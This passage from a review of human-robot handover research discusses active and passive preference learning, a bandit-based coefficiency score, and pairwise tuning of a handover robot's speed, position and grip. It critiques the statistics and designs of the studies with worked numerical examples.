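Bestick and colleagues compared two ways of deciding what to offer next. The passive method makes the offer that seems most comfortable so far. For each possible offer, the robot finds the most comfortable reachable posture under each of its guesses about the person's preferences. It then averages the discomfort of these postures, weighting each guess by how likely it currently seems, and picks the offer with the lowest average. The robot still learns from the person's response, but only as a by-product.

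The active method picks the offer expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when the robot is certain. In the one-joint example, offering 10° or 50° removes 0.71 bits of uncertainty on average, while offering 10° or 12° removes 0.007. To save computing time, the robot estimates this reduction as if people always made their most likely choice.

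At the start of the example, both methods would choose the offer with 10° and 50°, because it includes something fairly comfortable for either kind of person. Once the robot is 95% sure of 0°, the passive method would switch to the pair −2° and 2°, which has an expected cost of 0.19, against 0.25 for the wider pair. From then on, a robot using this method learns slowly, whether or not its estimate is right.

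An ideal robot would weigh the discomfort of each informative offer against the comfort it makes possible later. Bestick and colleagues note that this would take too much computation. There are separate methods for the related problem of choosing which sets of options to show people when they rank handovers directly.

### Simulated arms

The first tests used a simulated two-joint arm that moved in a plane. In each of 50 runs, the robot could choose from eight randomly generated objects and had up to five handovers. The active method learned the neutral posture and the joint weights faster than the passive one, and both methods did better overall than offering objects at random. But the active method's offers were less comfortable for the simulated person, especially in later handovers, when the passive method already had a decent estimate.

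The most informative objects allowed widely separated groups of postures. In tests with a simulated seven-jointed arm, Bestick and colleagues therefore used bicycle handlebars, which have two grips far apart, and a more compact U-shaped bicycle lock. The active method again learned faster, over up to ten handovers. When the passive method had to learn the joint weights, it ended up predicting choices worse than before any learning.

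The passive method is a poor way to learn the weights because it avoids large movements away from the neutral posture. Suppose the robot knows the neutral posture but not which joint the person minds moving more, the shoulder or the elbow. That joint has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, on the same scale as before. The person must move one of them by 20° and moves the elbow. This choice is 2.7 times as likely if they mind moving the shoulder more than if they mind moving the elbow more. The ratio would be only 1.06 for a 5° movement, but 55 for a 40° movement.

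This explains why the passive method learned little about the weights, but not why its predictions got worse. A likely reason is that Bestick and colleagues scored only the most probable estimate. When the evidence is weak, many estimates are almost equally probable, and the most probable one may be bad.

Even the active method left a good deal of uncertainty about the seven-jointed arm. The error in the neutral posture fell from roughly 2.4 radians towards 1.2, which is about 26 degrees per joint if spread evenly. The simulated people had cost functions of exactly the form the robot assumed, so the simulations can't show whether real people choose this way.

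### Handlebars, a lock and five people

Five people aged 20 to 28 then took the real handlebars and lock from a robot. (The paper lists only two women and one man, but its results include an 80% to 20% split, which is possible with five people but not three.) Rubber grips limited people to two places to hold each object, and the robot could choose from four poses for each object.

Everyone first had five handovers chosen by the active method and then five chosen by the passive method. They then took each object in eight different poses, and the researchers checked how well the two learned models predicted these 16 choices. The active method's model predicted better after the first two training handovers, but from the third onwards the two were almost equally accurate.

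The published scores make it hard to tell how good the predictions were. Bestick and colleagues report log likelihoods of about −74 to −66, but not how often the robot predicted the right grip. Guessing at random between two grips would score −11 over one person's 16 handovers, or −55 over all 80. The published scores are lower than both, so they probably measure how well the robot predicted the whole arm posture, and each grip allows many postures.

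The active method estimated four different neutral postures for the five people, and the passive method estimated two. If the four postures reflected real differences between people, the active method should have predicted the test choices better, but by the end it did not. The study also did not compare the learned models with one average posture for everyone, or with the group's earlier hand-written rule. It therefore provides little evidence that people benefit from individual estimates.

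### Why four of the five preferred the passive method

When they had to choose, four participants preferred the passive method and one preferred the active method. If nobody had a real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time. Bestick and colleagues interpret the split as a preference for comfort, but the ratings don't support this. Participants rated both methods 4.8 for physical ease and 4.6 for helpfulness, and rated the active method slightly higher for handing over objects in a way that made the task easier (4.8 against 4.6).

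The fixed order could also explain why people preferred the passive method, because everyone tried it second, after practising taking objects from the robot. The active method also used only the handlebars and the passive method only the lock, so those who preferred the passive method may have preferred taking a small lock to a wide set of handlebars. To separate these causes, the study would have needed to vary the order and use both objects with each method.

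In other settings, people have liked robots that ask questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach a humanoid robot concepts such as "house". They preferred the versions of the robot that asked about particular shapes to one that only accepted their examples, and found them more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. But these participants knew they were teaching, and answering a question meant swapping a piece of paper. In a handover, the receiver has no sign that an awkward offer is a question, so the robot may just seem clumsy.

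Telling people what the robot is unsure about might help. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants compared options while the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. One found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" this way, though others wanted to balance the features themselves. Answering preference questions was also far less physically demanding than moving a robot's arm by hand to demonstrate a task (3.8 against 31.7). The physical demand of taking handlebars at an awkward angle probably falls between the two. However, a person told that the robot is studying their wrist may stop taking objects in their usual way.

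The robot could limit the discomfort by mixing informative offers with comfortable ones. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) compared several ways of choosing questions in a study with 26 people and found that a hybrid was a good compromise between the robot's learning and the teacher's workload. In Bestick and colleagues' study, the active method's advantage lasted only two handovers, which suggests making one or two informative offers at the start and comfortable ones after that. Someone with a stiff shoulder might need more informative offers, because a robot that starts from an average arm has more to learn about theirs, but an awkward offer could also cause them pain.

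### A posture nobody measured

In this study, the robot inferred people's arm postures from their grips, because the researchers couldn't measure the postures accurately in real time. They told the robot only which grip the person had taken, and it recorded the most likely posture for that grip, according to a model specified in advance.

This can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose a person with a neutral posture of 40° can take the right grip at 10° or 30°, or the left grip at 80°, and takes the right grip at 30°. The model specified in advance predicts 10°, so the robot records 10° instead. Under the cost function used above, the recorded posture favours a neutral posture of 0° over 40° by about 7.5 to 1, whereas the true posture would have favoured 40° over 0° by about 7.2 to 1.

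The four neutral postures that the active method learned are therefore different combinations of grips, translated into arm angles by an assumed model. They might still help predict which grip someone will take next, but they are weak evidence about how comfortable that person's elbow is.

When a person's posture isn't measured directly, it is hard to infer from other information. *Ergonomically Intelligent Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes an attempt to estimate the posture of a seated person from the motion of a robot they were holding. Many postures fit the same motion, so the method also assumes that the person starts still and in a neutral posture. Tracking the arm continuously with cameras or sensors would require fewer assumptions.

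### Options the robot gets wrong

The robot may also be wrong about which postures a person could have chosen, for example if it doesn't notice that its own gripper is blocking a mug's handle. In the one-joint example, an unnoticed obstruction at 50° would force someone whose neutral posture is 40° to use 10°, and the robot would still raise its odds that the neutral posture is 0° by a factor of 8.4.

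Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of mistake in simulations where a robot learned from the routes a simulated person took across a grid. Most of the mistakes did no harm, because the robot still chose an equally good route. The worst ones happened when the robot wrongly believed that the best option for the person was available to them, and also didn't know about some options the person did have. These mistakes could cause losses ten times as large as the others, and in extreme cases the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

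An option can also be missing because a person never considers it. In another of these simulations, the person thought only of routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected a route that stopped short of the goal, so it learned badly. A receiver who doesn't notice that the far side of an object is free would mislead a handover robot in the same way. Freedman and colleagues point out that one kind of error is easy to detect. If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot's list of options must be wrong, and it should fall back on a safe default.

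Even a list that contains only real options can skew the inference if many of them are nearly identical. A person can usually hold the same grip with their elbow at slightly different heights, and the noisy-choice model counts each of these postures as a separate option. In the one-joint example, listing 50° three times would increase the strength of the evidence provided by choosing 10° from 8.4:1 to about 23:1, even though the handover is the same.

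*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether near-duplicates influence people in this way. Online participants chose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Among other participants, who saw two more good paths on the right, 41% went left, while the standard model predicted 23%. Bobu and colleagues' alternative, which gives less weight to options that resemble others, predicted 47.5%. This was closer to the observed share, and the 37 people in this condition were too few to distinguish the two. A handover robot could use the same correction, or compare only the best posture for each grip.

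### Habit and the next task

A robot with perfect sensors and a correct list of options would still have to work out why the person chose as they did. People often repeat a grasp because it worked before. In *Habit outweighs planning in grasp selection for object manipulation*, Herbort, Mathew and Kunde (2017) had 30 people turn a dial to a target. Before grasping a dial, people normally twist their hand against the direction of the turn so that the hand ends up in a comfortable position. Before a 90-degree turn, those who had practised only single turns twisted their hand by about 62 degrees.

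A second group practised turning the dial to the target and then to the opposite side. In this task, a large initial twist leads to an awkward final position, and they learned to twist by only about 27 degrees. When then asked for single turns, they twisted by about 38 degrees, which was only about a third of the way back to the twist that suited single turns. Herbort and colleagues therefore estimate that habit contributed about twice as much as planning. Some of the difference remained in a session a day or more later.

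Habit makes the robot overconfident, because the update treats each choice as independent evidence. If a person takes the same offer at 10° five times, the evidence for 0° over 40° grows from 8.4:1 to about 41,000:1, even though the person may have decided once and repeated that choice four times.

People also repeat where they hold an object rather than how they hold their arm. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people moved a plunger to a shelf, stepped onto or off a stool, and then moved it back. They grasped it close to where they had held it before, even when this required a very different posture. A robot that interpreted these grasps as choices between postures would infer a preference that the people didn't have.

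How a person takes an object also depends on what they plan to do next. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a waiter who picked up upside-down glasses with his thumb pointing down, an awkward grip that let him hold each glass comfortably once he had turned it over to pour. In laboratory versions of this task, people also accepted an uncomfortable grasp at the start so they could end in a more comfortable one. They did so less often when the final movement needed little precision, which suggests that control may matter more to them than comfort. If the waiter took the glasses from a robot that used Bestick and colleagues' cost function, the robot would infer that he finds a thumb-down posture comfortable, and might then offer him a bottle at the same angle.

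The receiver's next task also affects how people give objects. *Hand and Grasp Selection in a Preferential Reaching Task* describes an experiment in which people passed a hammer, a calculator or a stick to a partner. They chose grasps that made the object easy for the partner to use, but only when the partner was going to use it rather than put it down.

Bestick and colleagues do not say what participants did with the handlebars and the lock after taking them. If they only had to put them down, comfort at the moment of transfer may have been the main consideration, but in a workshop it often won't be. The robot could also account for how comfortable the person's posture will be when using the object, but it would need to know the task.

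Researchers could test the other explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a person keeps taking the right grip even after the robot turns the object to make the left grip easier to reach, the choice probably reflects habit. If they switch grips when told to put the object down instead of using it, the next task explains the choice. Asking people to rate their comfort after some of the handovers would help with the remaining cases.

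## Inferring comfort from posture, attention and reaction time

Bestick and colleagues had to guess each person's arm posture from the grip that person chose. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, measured posture directly with a motion-capture suit. They also recorded how soon people started to move and whether they were facing the object. Their robot handed a mug to each of 12 people 50 times and asked them nothing while it was learning. It scored every handover and used the scores to choose how to do the next one.

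The participants had an average age of 26 and had never worked with a robot arm. Each sat at a table, took the mug and put it under a coffee machine. The researchers asked them to act naturally, as if nobody were watching. Participants held down a button until they reached for the mug, so the robot could detect exactly when they started to move.

### How the robot scored a handover

The score is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning a better handover:

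score = (mental comfort + physical comfort + energy saving) / 3

The first part combines reaction time and attention:

mental comfort = [(1 − τ) + average attention] / 2

Here τ is the time between the start of the robot's movement and the start of the person's, divided by the duration of the robot's movement. The robot estimates attention from the direction of the person's head, because the suit does not track their eyes. For a mug that fits within a circle of radius 10 centimetres and is a metre away, attention is 1 if the head points within about 3 degrees of the mug, 0 if it points more than about 8 degrees away, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

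Lagomarsino and colleagues based this part on Kanda and colleagues' 2003 analysis of how people moved while interacting with a robot. People rated interactions more highly when they paid close attention to the robot and moved in time with it, and the two factors mattered about equally.

Physical comfort depends on how close the joints come to their limits. A joint scores 1 in the middle of its range and 0 at either end, so an elbow that bends from 0 to 150 degrees scores 1 at 75 degrees and 0.4 at 120. If a joint can move in several directions, each direction is scored and the joint gets the lowest score. The robot averages the scores of the right elbow and wrist at each moment, and keeps the lowest average from the interaction.

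The third part is 1 minus the ratio of the energy the robot used to the energy used by its most demanding movement. Suppose someone starts moving 2 seconds into a 5-second robot movement, so τ is 0.4, and their average attention is 0.9. Their mental comfort is then 0.75. If their worst posture scores 0.55 and the robot uses 80% of its maximum energy, the handover scores (0.75 + 0.55 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.50.

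The physical part improves on Bestick and colleagues' cost function, which covered only the moment of taking the object, by also covering what the person does next. A handover that leads to a twisted wrist at the coffee machine therefore gets a lower score. But if putting the mug under the machine always requires a worse posture than taking it, the handover posture has no effect on the score. The score also ignores the shoulder and back, so it misses some of the effort of reaching further. And it assumes that everyone is most comfortable in the middle of their range of motion, whereas Bestick and colleagues tried to learn each person's neutral posture.

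Dividing the reaction time by the duration of the robot's movement can also favour one speed without showing that the person likes it. The robot's movement could take 5 or 8 seconds. Someone who always starts moving after 2 seconds has a τ of 0.4 with the fast movement and 0.25 with the slow one, which favours the slow movement. Someone who always starts 1 second before the mug arrives has a τ of 0.8 with the fast movement and 0.875 with the slow one, which favours the fast movement.

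### Why the robot's own energy counts

Most handover robots that adapt to people try to make the handover easy for the receiver. Lagomarsino and colleagues argue that too much of this can make the person uneasy, because the robot may need a long, awkward movement to put the handle in exactly the right place. They therefore wanted a robot that saves effort for the pair as a whole, which psychologists call acting coefficiently.

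The term comes from *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019), in which 12 pairs of people moved a ball across a touchscreen. The first person dragged it to one of two gaps in a wall, and the second dragged it from there to the goal. The first person chose the shortest total path 85% of the time when it gave them the shorter part, and 97% of the time when it gave them the longer part. When both total paths were equally long, they took the longer part 79% of the time, so they also tended to help their partner.

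In that task, the shorter path was also the quicker one. Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by letting both partners drag objects at once, which doubled the effort but took no longer. People tended to choose the closer goal even when reaching it required more dragging in total, which suggests they were saving time. In a later experiment, distance affected neither time nor effort, but people still preferred the closer goal if the objects' positions were easy to notice, so they may have been using distance as a rule of thumb.

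This weakens the case for counting the robot's energy. A slower movement usually takes less energy because the arm accelerates less, so the energy term probably favours an 8-second movement over a 5-second one. If people mainly want to save time, the robot should save time rather than energy. Both touchscreen studies also involved human partners, and people may care less about a motor's effort than about a person's.

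Lagomarsino and colleagues asked participants which factors the robot should consider most. They calculated average weights from the answers of 0.33 for mental comfort, 0.26 for physical comfort and 0.41 for the robot's part. But the published questionnaire describes the robot's part as "the appropriateness and fluency of robot motion", and someone can want fluent movement without caring how much energy it takes.

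Equal weights in the formula don't give the three parts equal influence, because the robot compares handovers and a part matters only to the extent that it varies between them. If energy saving ranges from 0 to 0.3 and physical comfort only from 0.5 to 0.6, energy has three times the influence. The robot would choose a handover that scored 0.10 worse for the person if it scored 0.12 better on energy saving. Lagomarsino and colleagues left the comparison between the combined score and scores that use only one part to later work.

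### Choosing among twelve handovers

The robot could set the mug's orientation to 30, 90 or 150 degrees, its distance from the person to 30 or 45 centimetres, and the duration of its movement to 5 or 8 seconds, which makes 12 combinations. The robot has to use some handovers to find out how good each combination is, and should use the best one for the rest. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

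The robot tried each combination once. After that, it always picked the combination with the highest value of

average score so far + 0.1 · √( (ln t / N) · min(1/4, V) )

where t is the number of handovers so far, N is how often the robot has used this combination, and V is a deliberately high estimate of how much its scores vary. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the robot uses a combination more, and grows slowly while the robot neglects it.

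The estimate V equals the observed variance plus √(2 ln t / N). Even if the robot used one combination in all 38 remaining handovers, the square-root term would be about 0.45, which is above the cap of 1/4. The cap therefore always applies in a session this short, and the bonus is 0.05 · √(ln t / N).

Suppose that after 40 handovers, the robot has used one combination 16 times with an average score of 0.70, and another twice with an average of 0.66. Adding their bonuses of 0.024 and 0.068 gives totals of 0.724 and 0.728, so the robot tries the second combination again. If this handover scores 0.60, the second combination's average drops to 0.64 and its total to about 0.70, so the robot goes back to the first.

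The rule comes from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). They proved a limit on how much a simpler version loses by not always choosing the best option. The version used here did better in their simulations, which ran for 100,000 rounds, but they could not prove a limit for it. Even the proven limit is too loose to be useful after 50 handovers. If the other 11 combinations were each 0.1 worse than the best, the robot could lose at most 5 points in total, while the limit would be more than 3,400.

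Auer and colleagues also assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but a person's reactions to a robot probably change over time. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* found that some people change how they take objects over repeated handovers, and in handovers between people, receivers started reacting faster within six trials. If people get quicker with practice, a combination that the robot tries first will score worse than one it tries twelfth, even if the person likes both equally. The robot may then take many handovers to correct the mistake, because it seldom returns to low-scoring combinations.

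### Comparison with what people said they preferred

After the 50 handovers, participants said which orientation, distance and speed they had found most comfortable. Lagomarsino and colleagues compared these answers with the settings the robot had learned. Random settings would have matched, on average, a third of the preferred orientations and half of the preferred distances and speeds.

| Setting | Options | Matches out of 12 | Average at random | Chance of at least this many matches at random |
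|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Distance | 2 | 9 | 6 | 7.3% |
| Speed | 2 | 9 | 6 | 7.3% |

None of these results is convincing alone. Together, they give 25 matches out of 36, compared with an average of 16 expected by chance. If all 36 were independent, a total this high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the robot's choices were probably related to what people said.

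Lagomarsino and colleagues conclude that the method performed well for ten of the 12 participants, because at least one setting matched their preference. Choosing settings at random would do just as well on average, since the chance of getting all three wrong is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in six, which leaves ten of 12 people with at least one match.

The same result looks better when matches are counted per person. If the other two participants had no matches, all 25 matches belong to ten people, and at least five of those people must have matched on all three settings. With random choices, one person in 12 would match on all three.

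A robot can beat random choices without learning anything about individuals. Suppose nine of the 12 people preferred the slow movement, and the energy term led the robot to choose it for everyone. The robot would match nine preferences. A robot fixed at the more popular of two speeds would match at least six people, and possibly nine or more. To show that the robot had adapted to each person, the researchers would need to compare its matches with those of the best single setting for the group.

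The timing of the questions may also have increased the agreement. People gave their preferences after a session in which the robot had increasingly repeated the combination it had selected, so some may have picked a distance or speed because they had got used to it. They had experienced some of the alternatives only once or twice, perhaps a quarter of an hour earlier. The researchers could have reduced this problem by asking about preferences after a short trial of all 12 combinations, before the learning began.

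The agreement on speed is harder to interpret because the robot had not fully settled on one. In the last 25 handovers, it kept switching between the two speeds much more than between distances or orientations, and the researchers counted the speed it used most. They conclude that speed is less relevant to the robot's decisions, but people may care about speed in ways that the score doesn't capture.

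People were only moderately satisfied with the robot's movement at the end of the experiment, giving it an average of 3.58 out of 5 for meeting their preferences. They agreed more strongly that they had felt as comfortable as with another person (4.17). Their trust scores were 17.8% higher than the averages that Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb had published for 155 people. But those people had worked with other robots in other tasks, and nobody in this study tried a robot that didn't adapt, so the difference may have little to do with the robot's learning.

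### Why the learned handover was bound to look better

Lagomarsino and colleagues also compared the scores of each person's learned combination with those of all that person's other handovers. The median score was 10.6% higher with the learned combination (p<.001), and the two human parts of the score also improved significantly (p=.027). These differences are not strong evidence that learning improved the handovers, because the robot had chosen the learned combination for its high score. The comparison was therefore likely to favour that combination even if all 12 were equally good.

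Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) explain in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the option with the highest average has usually been lucky as well as good, so selecting it on that basis biases its average upward. Suppose all 12 combinations have a true score of 0.70, and each measured average has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest average will then exceed the mean of the other 11 by about 0.09, an apparent improvement of 13% even though all the combinations are equally good.

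The robot's later choices change this bias in two ways. The robot keeps using the winning combination, and the additional scores tend to bring a lucky average back down. But when a combination starts with an unlucky score, the robot uses it less, so few later scores can bring its average back up. Shin and colleagues prove that this kind of selective sampling makes an option's average too low, so the combinations that the robot abandoned may look worse than they are. The net effect depends on how noisy the scores were, which Lagomarsino and colleagues do not report.

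Practice makes the comparison even less fair, because the robot used the learned combination mostly late in the session and many of the others mostly near the start. If people reacted faster or looked at the mug more steadily as they got used to the task, that change would look like an effect of the learned combination.

Comparing handovers by people's stated preferences avoids the first problem, because the robot's scores did not decide which settings counted as preferred. Handovers with the preferred settings scored 4.6% higher than the others (p=.07). This difference is a better test of whether the score measures what people like, but it is uncertain and less than half the improvement with the learned settings. It may also include some effect of practice, since the preferred and learned settings were often the same.

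The researchers could have tested the improvement by stopping the learning after 50 handovers, then running new handovers with the learned combination and a sensible fixed one in random order. Early luck would not carry over to the new scores, and practice would affect both combinations equally.

### The woman who always watched the mug

Participant 12 concentrated hard on the task and did it the same way every time, even when the robot's settings were far from what she wanted. Lagomarsino and colleagues say the robot therefore learned her preferred settings only from its own energy use.

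The robot chooses among 12 combinations by comparing their scores. If a person's mental comfort is 0.8 and physical comfort is 0.6 in every handover, these values add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect which combination the robot chooses. It picks the one that saves the most energy. It also becomes more confident in this choice, because the person's steady behaviour makes the scores less noisy.

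She may have behaved this way because she was in an experiment. Participants wore a motion-capture suit and had to hold down a button between handovers, which made it hard to act as if nobody were watching. But some people would do the same in a factory, where looking away from a moving robot arm could be dangerous. They would then be paying attention out of caution, whether or not they were comfortable.

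### The man who looked away when he was comfortable

The score had a more serious problem with Participant 2, who tended to get distracted and start moving later when the robot's movements were easier for him to read and predict. The score treats both reactions as signs of discomfort, so it gave the robot an incentive to avoid the movements that suited him.

Suppose his average attention is 0.6 and his τ is 0.5 when the movement is easy to follow, so his mental comfort comes out at 0.55. When the movement is confusing, he watches closely and starts early, so his attention is 0.9, his τ is 0.3, and his mental comfort comes out at 0.80. This adds about 0.08 to the confusing movement's total score. That is more than the 0.068 bonus for a combination used twice in the example above, so the robot could quickly come to favour the wrong movement, and more handovers would reinforce the error.

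His behaviour makes sense because someone who knows when and where the mug will arrive doesn't have to watch it. The earlier analysis of human movement found that attention and high ratings went together across interactions, but this doesn't mean that each person pays more attention when they are more comfortable. The task also affects attention. People who did arithmetic while unloading the dish rack in Huang and colleagues' study had good reason to look away from the robot, however well it behaved.

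### The man who got what he asked for and still complained

The robot learned the settings that participant 5 said he preferred, but he also said it had not made the mug easy to grasp. Lagomarsino and colleagues found this puzzling because the three orientations were spread evenly over the range. They took it as a reason to question how reliable people's stated preferences are.

His two answers may not conflict, because he may have chosen the best of the three orientations and still found it awkward. The orientations were 60 degrees apart, so even within the range tested, the best one for him could have been up to 30 degrees from the nearest option. The robot also couldn't change the mug's height, its tilt or how firmly it held the mug.

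If people's answers really are unreliable, that casts doubt on the successes as well as the failures, because the main evidence that the robot learned what people wanted is that its settings matched their answers. Researchers could check how consistent the answers are by asking the same people again on another day, or test whether people recognise their own settings in a blind comparison.

Mismatches between bodily signs and self-reports also occur with other robots. In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026), people practised job interviews with a robot while the researchers recorded their facial expressions and asked how anxious they felt. For 32.1% of participants, one measure of anxiety rose while the other fell. Changes in negative facial expressions barely correlated with changes in reported anxiety (r=0.005). Faces and reaching movements are different signals, so this rate does not apply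 to handovers, but it suggests that participants like 2 and 12 are not rare exceptions.

### What a few questions could add

Lagomarsino and colleagues suggest measuring more signals and giving each part of the score a personal weight. More signals might help with participant 12 if something else about her changed when she was uncomfortable, but personal weights would not, because a constant multiplied by any weight is still a constant. For participant 2, the weight on attention would have to be negative. The questionnaire measured the weights by asking how important his mental comfort was to him, and the robot could not learn a negative weight from that answer.

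*Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), which studies people working with robots in construction, also says that physiological signals such as heart rate and muscle activity may relate differently to the effort people feel depending on the person, task and environment. A robot therefore has to learn what a signal means for a particular person as well as which handover produces it.

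A few ratings during the first 12 handovers could give the robot a first estimate of how a person's attention relates to their comfort. If someone gives higher ratings when they look away, the robot can reverse the sign of the attention term, and if their ratings are unrelated to attention, it can drop the term. The estimate would be rough, and the robot would have to ask for ratings instead of learning only from observation. Afterwards, it could return to silent measurement, with an occasional question to check that the relationship still held.

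The robot could have detected participant 12's problem without asking her anything, because her measurements hardly changed from one combination to the next. It could then have used a sensible default instead of falling back on its own energy use. Participant 2's measurements changed with the robot's behaviour, just as they would for someone who watched the mug when comfortable and looked away when annoyed, so only his answers could have shown that the robot was interpreting his measurements backwards.

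## Tuning a handover by repeated choice

Asking people which handover they prefer avoids the need to interpret their reaction times. But each question requires at least two handovers, and people have to stay willing to answer. Gupte and colleagues kept the questions simple by changing one setting at a time. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank whole movements, and chose the movements so that people could tell them apart and see the robot improve.

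### An eye test with a robot arm

Gupte and colleagues tuned a robot arm by asking 30 students and researchers to say, after every two handovers, which one they preferred. The participants sat across a table from the arm and knew whether it was changing its speed, its position or the force of its grip.

The robot's maximum speed could be set from 0.1 to 0.8 metres per second, in steps of 0.1. If someone's ideal speed were 0.6 and they always picked the option closer to it, they would answer four questions under the published algorithm.

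| Comparison | Options (m/s) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 and 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 and 0.55 | 0.55 |

The person first chooses between the two ends of the range, then between the winner and the midpoint. After that, the robot pairs the latest winner with a new option. If the person has just switched to the new option, the next one is a step in from the option they rejected, which is how 0.8 leads to 0.7. If they have kept the old option, the robot tries one on the other side of it. The search ends when the next two options would be too close together, or when the person has picked the same option four times in a row. Here the next pair would be 0.55 and 0.6, which are only half a step apart, so the robot keeps 0.55.

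The algorithm does not model noisy choice, so the effect of a mistake depends on when it happens. If this person picked 0.1 by mistake in the first comparison, the search would still end at 0.55, after one extra question. If they picked 0.8 by mistake in the second comparison, the next pair would be 0.8 and 0.7. Those are exactly one step apart, so the published pseudo-code would stop and keep 0.8. It would also stop and keep 0.8 for someone whose ideal was 0.7 and who had made no mistake.

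The robot may have run a slightly different program from the pseudo-code, which would require five comparisons for anyone who settled in the middle of a range. Most participants kept the object centered between left and right, yet that setting took only 3.2 comparisons on average.

Across all five settings, people made an average of 19.2 comparisons, which took 10 to 12 minutes and about 38 handovers. The robot keeps the number this low, for a choice among more than 20,000 combinations, by tuning the settings in a fixed order (speed, distance, side, height, release threshold) and never returning to an earlier one. This works well if the best value of one setting doesn't depend on the others. But someone might choose a fast speed when the arm stops at a moderate distance, then bring the handover closer and find the same speed alarming, with no chance to slow the arm down again.

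### Where the settings ended up

| Setting | Range | Step | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 0.1 to 0.8 m/s | 0.1 m/s | Faster than the middle of the range (p<.001) |
| Distance | 20 cm | 2.5 cm | Closer than the middle (p<.01), but mostly not the closest |
| Side | 20 cm left to 20 cm right | 7.5 cm | Centre for 22 people, dominant hand's side for 8 |
| Height | 20 cm | 2.5 cm | Lower than the middle (p<.001) |
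| Release threshold | 13 to 23 N | 2 N | Lower than the middle (p<.02) |

Gupte and colleagues emphasise that every participant ended up with different settings. People who answered at random would also have ended up with different settings, because five settings leave plenty of room to differ. As with the learned handshakes, researchers would have to tune the robot twice for the same people to find out how much of the variation reflects taste.

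All eight people who moved the object off-centre moved it towards their dominant hand, which would happen only once in 256 times if direction and handedness were unrelated. The group shared the clearest patterns, so an engineer could build them into a better default, with a fairly fast arm that offers the object low, close and in the centre. The engineer could also ask each person which hand they use. The study didn't compare personal settings with a default of this kind.

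Many participants said they would have liked a release threshold below the 13 N minimum, which is nearly four times the weight of a 350-gram mug. The minimum is also above the 10 N that everyone disliked in Hendrich and colleagues' experiment, so the whole range may have been uncomfortable. Gupte and colleagues set the minimum high to make the robot reliable, but accidental releases still caused four of the eight failed handovers.

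A setting at the end of its range is ambiguous. With a minimum of 13 N, someone who wants 2 N gives the same answers as someone who wants 13 N, and the robot stores 13 N for both. The researchers learned about this problem only because participants told them. A robot could check for it by counting how many people finish at the end of a range, or by asking people afterwards whether they would have gone further.

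People tended towards low thresholds less strongly than towards high speeds or low positions, so a fair number probably finished well above 13 N. Some may have liked a firm grip, while others may not have felt much difference between the options, a possibility that the next part of the experiment helps to check.

### Recognising your own handover

After tuning, each person took the object five times with their own settings. They then compared five pairs of handovers. In each pair, one handover used their settings and the other changed a single setting by one or two steps. The researchers asked people to identify the one with their own settings.

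Participants were right 3.19 times out of 5 on average, where guessing would give 2.5. With 30 people, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But if people either recognised their handover or guessed, they recognised it only about 28% of the time.

| Setting changed | Size of the change | Score (guessing gives 0.50) | Share recognised, if the rest guessed |
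|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 to 0.2 m/s | 0.75 | 50% |
| Release threshold | 2 to 4 N | 0.58 | 16% |
| Location | 2.5 to 5 cm in distance or height, 7.5 to 15 cm sideways | 0.53 | 6% |

Gupte and colleagues do not report how many pairs tested each setting, but these scores add up to 3.19 if two pairs tested speed, two tested force and one tested location. If so, only the speed result is clearly better than guessing. Random guessing would score at least 0.58 on force about one time in eight, and at least 0.53 on location more than two times in five.

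People still seemed to care where the robot held the object, since their choices of height and distance clearly leaned in one direction when the options were far apart. But the test shows that differences of a few centimetres were hard to notice, so the robot could probably have used larger steps and asked fewer questions. The choices in the last comparisons for location, when the options were closest together, may have been little better than random.

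The participants who did best in the test had tuned their settings to the ends of the ranges. They may have had stronger preferences, but their test was also easier. Someone who chose the fastest speed only has to remember that it was the fastest, because every altered version is slower, while someone who chose a middle speed has to remember the exact speed.

People had just taken the object five times with their own settings, so they could also have identified the most familiar handover without liking it more. Chappuis and colleagues asked a more useful question, which was whether people preferred their learned handshake or a slightly altered one. If Gupte and colleagues had asked about both recognition and preference, they could have separated people who couldn't feel a change from people who felt it and didn't mind.

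### More fluent by the stopwatch

Gupte and colleagues also compared five handovers before tuning, at near-average settings, with the five after it. After tuning, the delay between one partner finishing and the other starting was shorter, the robot was idle for less of the time, and the person was idle for more of it (all p<.01). The researchers counted the person's extra idle time as an improvement too, following a 2019 study by Guy Hoffman in which people who watched simulated teamwork rated it as more fluent when the human had more time to rest.

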